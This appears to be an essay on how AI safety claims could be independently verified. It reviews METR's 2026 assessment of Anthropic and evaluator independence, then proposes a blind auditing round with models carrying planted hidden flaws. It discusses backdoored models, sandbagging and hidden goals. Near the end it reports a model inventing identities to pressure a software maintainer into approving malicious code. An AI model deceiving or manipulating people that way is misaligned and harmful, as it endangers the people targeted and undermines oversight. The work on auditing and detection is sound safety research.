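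Carlsmith and Wentworth disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect the most trouble where no experiment or proof can settle a question, and Carlsmith accepts that a mistake in a safety assessment could be much harder to recover from than a failed training run. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter argues that alignment research may be at a permanent disadvantage, because companies can measure AI's capabilities by the money it earns, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate its alignment. Carlsmith and Wentworth mainly disagree about how far people can get with the parts they can measure. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that these are enough to build a trustworthy AI researcher, which could then help with the rest. Wentworth thinks people first need to understand the problem much better themselves.

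Researchers could test part of this disagreement using known answers. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use it to reach the same results. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a collection of research articles while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Both experiments would measure how well people can check work they couldn't have produced, but they would be less informative about Wentworth's main worry because the organisers would already know which questions to ask.

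## Who could verify safety results, and under what rules

An experiment with hidden errors needs an organiser who chooses the material, keeps the answers secret and has no stake in the result. CASP plays this role for protein structure prediction. Several organisations examine AI companies, but they mostly review one company at a time, on terms the company helps set.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

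METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. From August to October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If a company's models help build their successors, the models may improve faster than anyone can test them.

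According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

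The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

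METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR reasonably gave this little weight, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

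The public evidence alone is compatible with only a slight acceleration, since some analyses put it at 1.1. METR's confidence therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and of what might slow the research down. METR had the right to say where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

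Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a better training method could speed up the process METR was worried about. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would say the same, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Outsiders can't recheck METR's conclusions the way anyone who distrusts a CASP assessor can rescore the predictions.

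### What METR found in Anthropic's own reports

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less definite in a private version that METR was allowed to read. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

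The public statement could be literally true, since 1.97 is below 2, but the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

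METR had found a different kind of problem in a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) also criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and judged the evidence inadequate for the conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because later tests and experience had shown that the model could not do the research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

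These reviews show that an outside evaluator can find real problems even when the company controls publication. METR found them largely by comparing the company's public statements with the underlying material, which few outsiders see.

### Is METR independent enough?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to what its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out its criteria for evaluators, including expertise and no equity in the company, and names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

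METR had previously worked under weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They also had to base it on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat living with or dating someone at the audited company as a conflict of interest. During the 2026 assessment, one member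 of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could report this but could not insist on the check. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress use its subpoena power, which no private evaluator has, to get the full evidence from the company.

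### Governments, rivals and auditors

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests companies' models by agreement and also does its own research, including the sandbagging game in which investigators did badly. It is publicly funded, so it does not depend financially on the companies it tests, but it had no legal power at first to demand access to their models.

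Companies can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on four OpenAI models while OpenAI ran its own tests on two of Anthropic's, and both published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them. But each company chose its own tests and knew whose models it was testing, so the tests were neither blind nor standardized. They could also have gone easy on each other to avoid retaliation, though the published criticisms give no particular sign of that.

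The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It promotes outside audits but doesn't conduct them. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR had unusually deep access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it relied on records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, so its work was far from the highest level.

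The European Union comes closest to legally requiring external evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use an outside evaluator. The code of practice published in July 2025 requires companies that sign its safety chapter to use one, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce its rules on these models from 2 August 2026. In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators.

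| Working part of CASP | Nearest equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Occasional auditing games; reviews of companies have no answer key |
| Independent assessors | METR and government institutes, with access that companies mostly control |
| Common scores | Some shared benchmarks, but each company chooses much of its own evidence |
| Controls | Harmless models, in some auditing games |
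| Regular rounds | METR's repeated company reviews |
| Published failures | METR's critical reviews, apart from what companies redact |
| Stable funding | Grants and government budgets |

METR (2025) planned periodic assessments of individual companies, which it could combine into one assessment of the whole industry. It took a step towards this with a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write out before answering.

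Money is less scarce than it was for CASP. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. That is more than 100 times CASP's federal grant for 2024, though the commitments may cover several years.

A shortage of testable claims may be the greater obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has similarly stressed repeatable tests and expertise as well as access.

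### One possible design for a blind round

The design below illustrates how CASP's methods could carry over to AI safety. It would test methods for finding hidden flaws by applying them to models with planted flaws. The organisers would use publicly available models, so they would not need any company's secrets.

1. **Building the models.** Several teams each train hidden flaws into some models and harmless quirks into others. They give both kinds a similar amount of extra training, so that signs of retraining don't reveal the answer. Builders may not enter the round.
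2. **Checking the flaws.** A separate team confirms that each flaw appears as often as its builder claims. Without this step, a model might be listed as dangerous even though the training had failed.
3. **Locking the key.** An office that neither builds models nor competes keeps the list of flaws. Before the round opens it publishes a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The office adds random text to the file first, so that nobody can work out the contents by trying possible lists.
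4. **Investigating.** Teams first get only the ability to chat with each model. They submit their answers, then receive the model's internal parameters and answer again. Everyone has the same limits on time and computing, and nobody sees a score until the round closes.
5. **Judging.** For each model a team gives the probability that it has a flaw and one description of what the flaw is. Assessors who don't know the teams' names compare the descriptions with the key.
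6. **Publishing.** The office releases every answer and score, including the failures, along with the key. It also releases the models unless they are dangerous.

The two stages of access would show how much a method depends on seeing inside the model. AuditBench's AI agent did much better with the best tool than with chat alone, so a combined ranking could hide a large difference. Asking for one description also makes the test stricter than AuditBench, where one correct guess out of ten was enough.

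The organisers should run a few controls themselves. One could be a public AI agent that only chats with the models, because a new method that can't beat it adds little. Another could be the previous round's winner, unchanged. If both the old winner and the new entrants do better than last time, the models have probably become easier. A third would call every model flawed, and any sensible scoring rule should rank it badly.

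### How many models the round would need

Suppose one method detects 60% of flaws on average and another 80%. In a test on ten flawed models, the weaker method would match or beat the stronger one about 22% of the time by luck. The auditing games at the UK institute and at Anthropic used only five models each, so neither could have reliably shown which of two such methods was better.

A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two detection rates, the number of flawed models needed for each method is approximately

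$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% one. For rates of 60% and 80%,

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.16)}{0.04}\approx 78$$

or about 80 models per method. Separating 70% from 80% would take about 290.

The formula assumes that each method gets its own set of models. In a blind round, all the teams would examine the same models, which can reduce the number needed. If the stronger method found nearly everything that the weaker one did, about 45 models might be enough. But the organisers can't know beforehand whether the two methods will find quite different flaws, so it is sensible to plan for 80.

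It also matters how different the flaws are. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each in four versions. A method that finds one version of a flaw is more likely to find the others. If *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between results on versions of the same flaw, then *n* models provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With four versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would count as only about 22. CASP16 had the same problem with its 190 or so drug-like molecules that all bind to autotaxin. The organisers should therefore aim for 80 different flaws, even if this means making only one version of each.

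The round would also need harmless models. If a method raised no false alarms on 40 of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Including these, a full round might have about 120 models. This seems feasible, because one research group built AuditBench's 56. The organisers could also spread the models over several rounds if they kept some methods unchanged for comparison.

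### Registering tests and repeating results

Ten teams would make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the organisers tested every pair at the 5% level, they should expect about two differences to appear by luck alone. They could avoid this by stating before the round which comparisons count. Researchers can register ordinary safety tests in the same way, by recording the model, the measure, the pass mark and the planned analysis before they see any results.

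Registration would have helped with METR's work at Anthropic. Different analyses gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9, and readers would have more reason to trust the figure of 1.9 if METR had publicly committed in advance to the analysis that produced it. A register would also have listed the check on computing power that Anthropic later dropped, so the public would have learned of it even if the evaluator had been less candid than METR. Anthropic and METR could also have agreed beforehand which measurement to use in deciding whether research had sped up by a factor of two.

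A company could register a confidential test by publishing a hash of the plan and revealing the plan later. This would prove that the plan had not changed, but the company could still register twenty plans and reveal only the one whose test it passed. The register would therefore have to show how many plans each company had filed, and companies would have to reveal all of them eventually.

Other laboratories would also need money to repeat published results, since researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's work. A replication fund could cover their computing costs and pay the original researchers to answer questions. Anthropic found that a method its automated researchers developed brought no clear gain on a larger model. Outsiders might find other limits by testing such methods on models Anthropic does not own.

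The fund should choose some results at random. Critics usually re-examine famous or suspicious work, so their findings, like the known cases of data leakage, are poor evidence of how often ordinary results fail. If a fund repeated 30 randomly chosen safety results and nine failed, the true failure rate would probably lie between 15% and 49%. That range is wide, but it would be more informative than a list of known failures. The rest of the money could go to repeating results that a company relies on when it decides to release a model.

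### Objections

Teams that compete to find planted flaws will get better at finding them. They might learn to recognise the traces that narrow training leaves in a model, which may be absent when a flaw arises naturally. Giving the harmless models similar training removes part of this shortcut. Having new builders plant the flaws in each round would make it harder for competitors to learn one builder's habits, and the organisers should never reuse a model after publishing its answer. AI agents that enter later rounds may have been trained on text about earlier ones, so even a new version of an old flaw could be too easy for them to find.

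**Trade secrets.** A round on public models avoids exposing trade secrets to evaluators, but an assessment of a company's own systems can't. The more confidential material evaluators hold, the more attractive they are to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators could reduce the risk by running registered tests on the company's computers and taking away only the scores and an agreed description of the method. But this wouldn't help when the scores themselves are secret, and many of Anthropic's redactions seem to have been scores.

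A published recipe for hiding sabotage in a model could help someone do it. Builders could usually plant something harmless but technically similar, such as favouring an invented company instead of inserting faulty code. The organisers could delay publishing the few recipes that remained dangerous, if they announced the length of the delay in advance. Tests can also cause harm while running, so a blind round should keep the models away from the open internet. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

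Refusing payment, as METR did, only partly frees evaluators from depending on the companies they judge, since a company can also reward a friendly evaluator with access. Companies could pay into a common fund run by a body that assigns the evaluators, so that no company could choose its own or drop one that criticised it. This would work much better if a law required companies to take part. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would also help, because other scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly.

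**The most important claims have no answer key.** Nobody can plant the flaw that matters most, a goal that a future model develops on its own and successfully hides. A method that finds 80% of planted flaws might find almost no such goals. The organisers could get some idea of the difference by including flaws that arose in several ways. Some could come from training a model directly on the bad behaviour. Others could be side effects of rewarding a model for success on tasks it can cheat at. A few could be real flaws that users found in released models, provided the teams had not heard of them. If the detection rate fell steadily from the first kind to the last, as AlphaFold 3's accuracy fell on molecules unlike its training data, a developer would have good reason not to rely on the 80%. If the rate stayed the same, the result would be encouraging but would still cover only flaws that someone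 had noticed.
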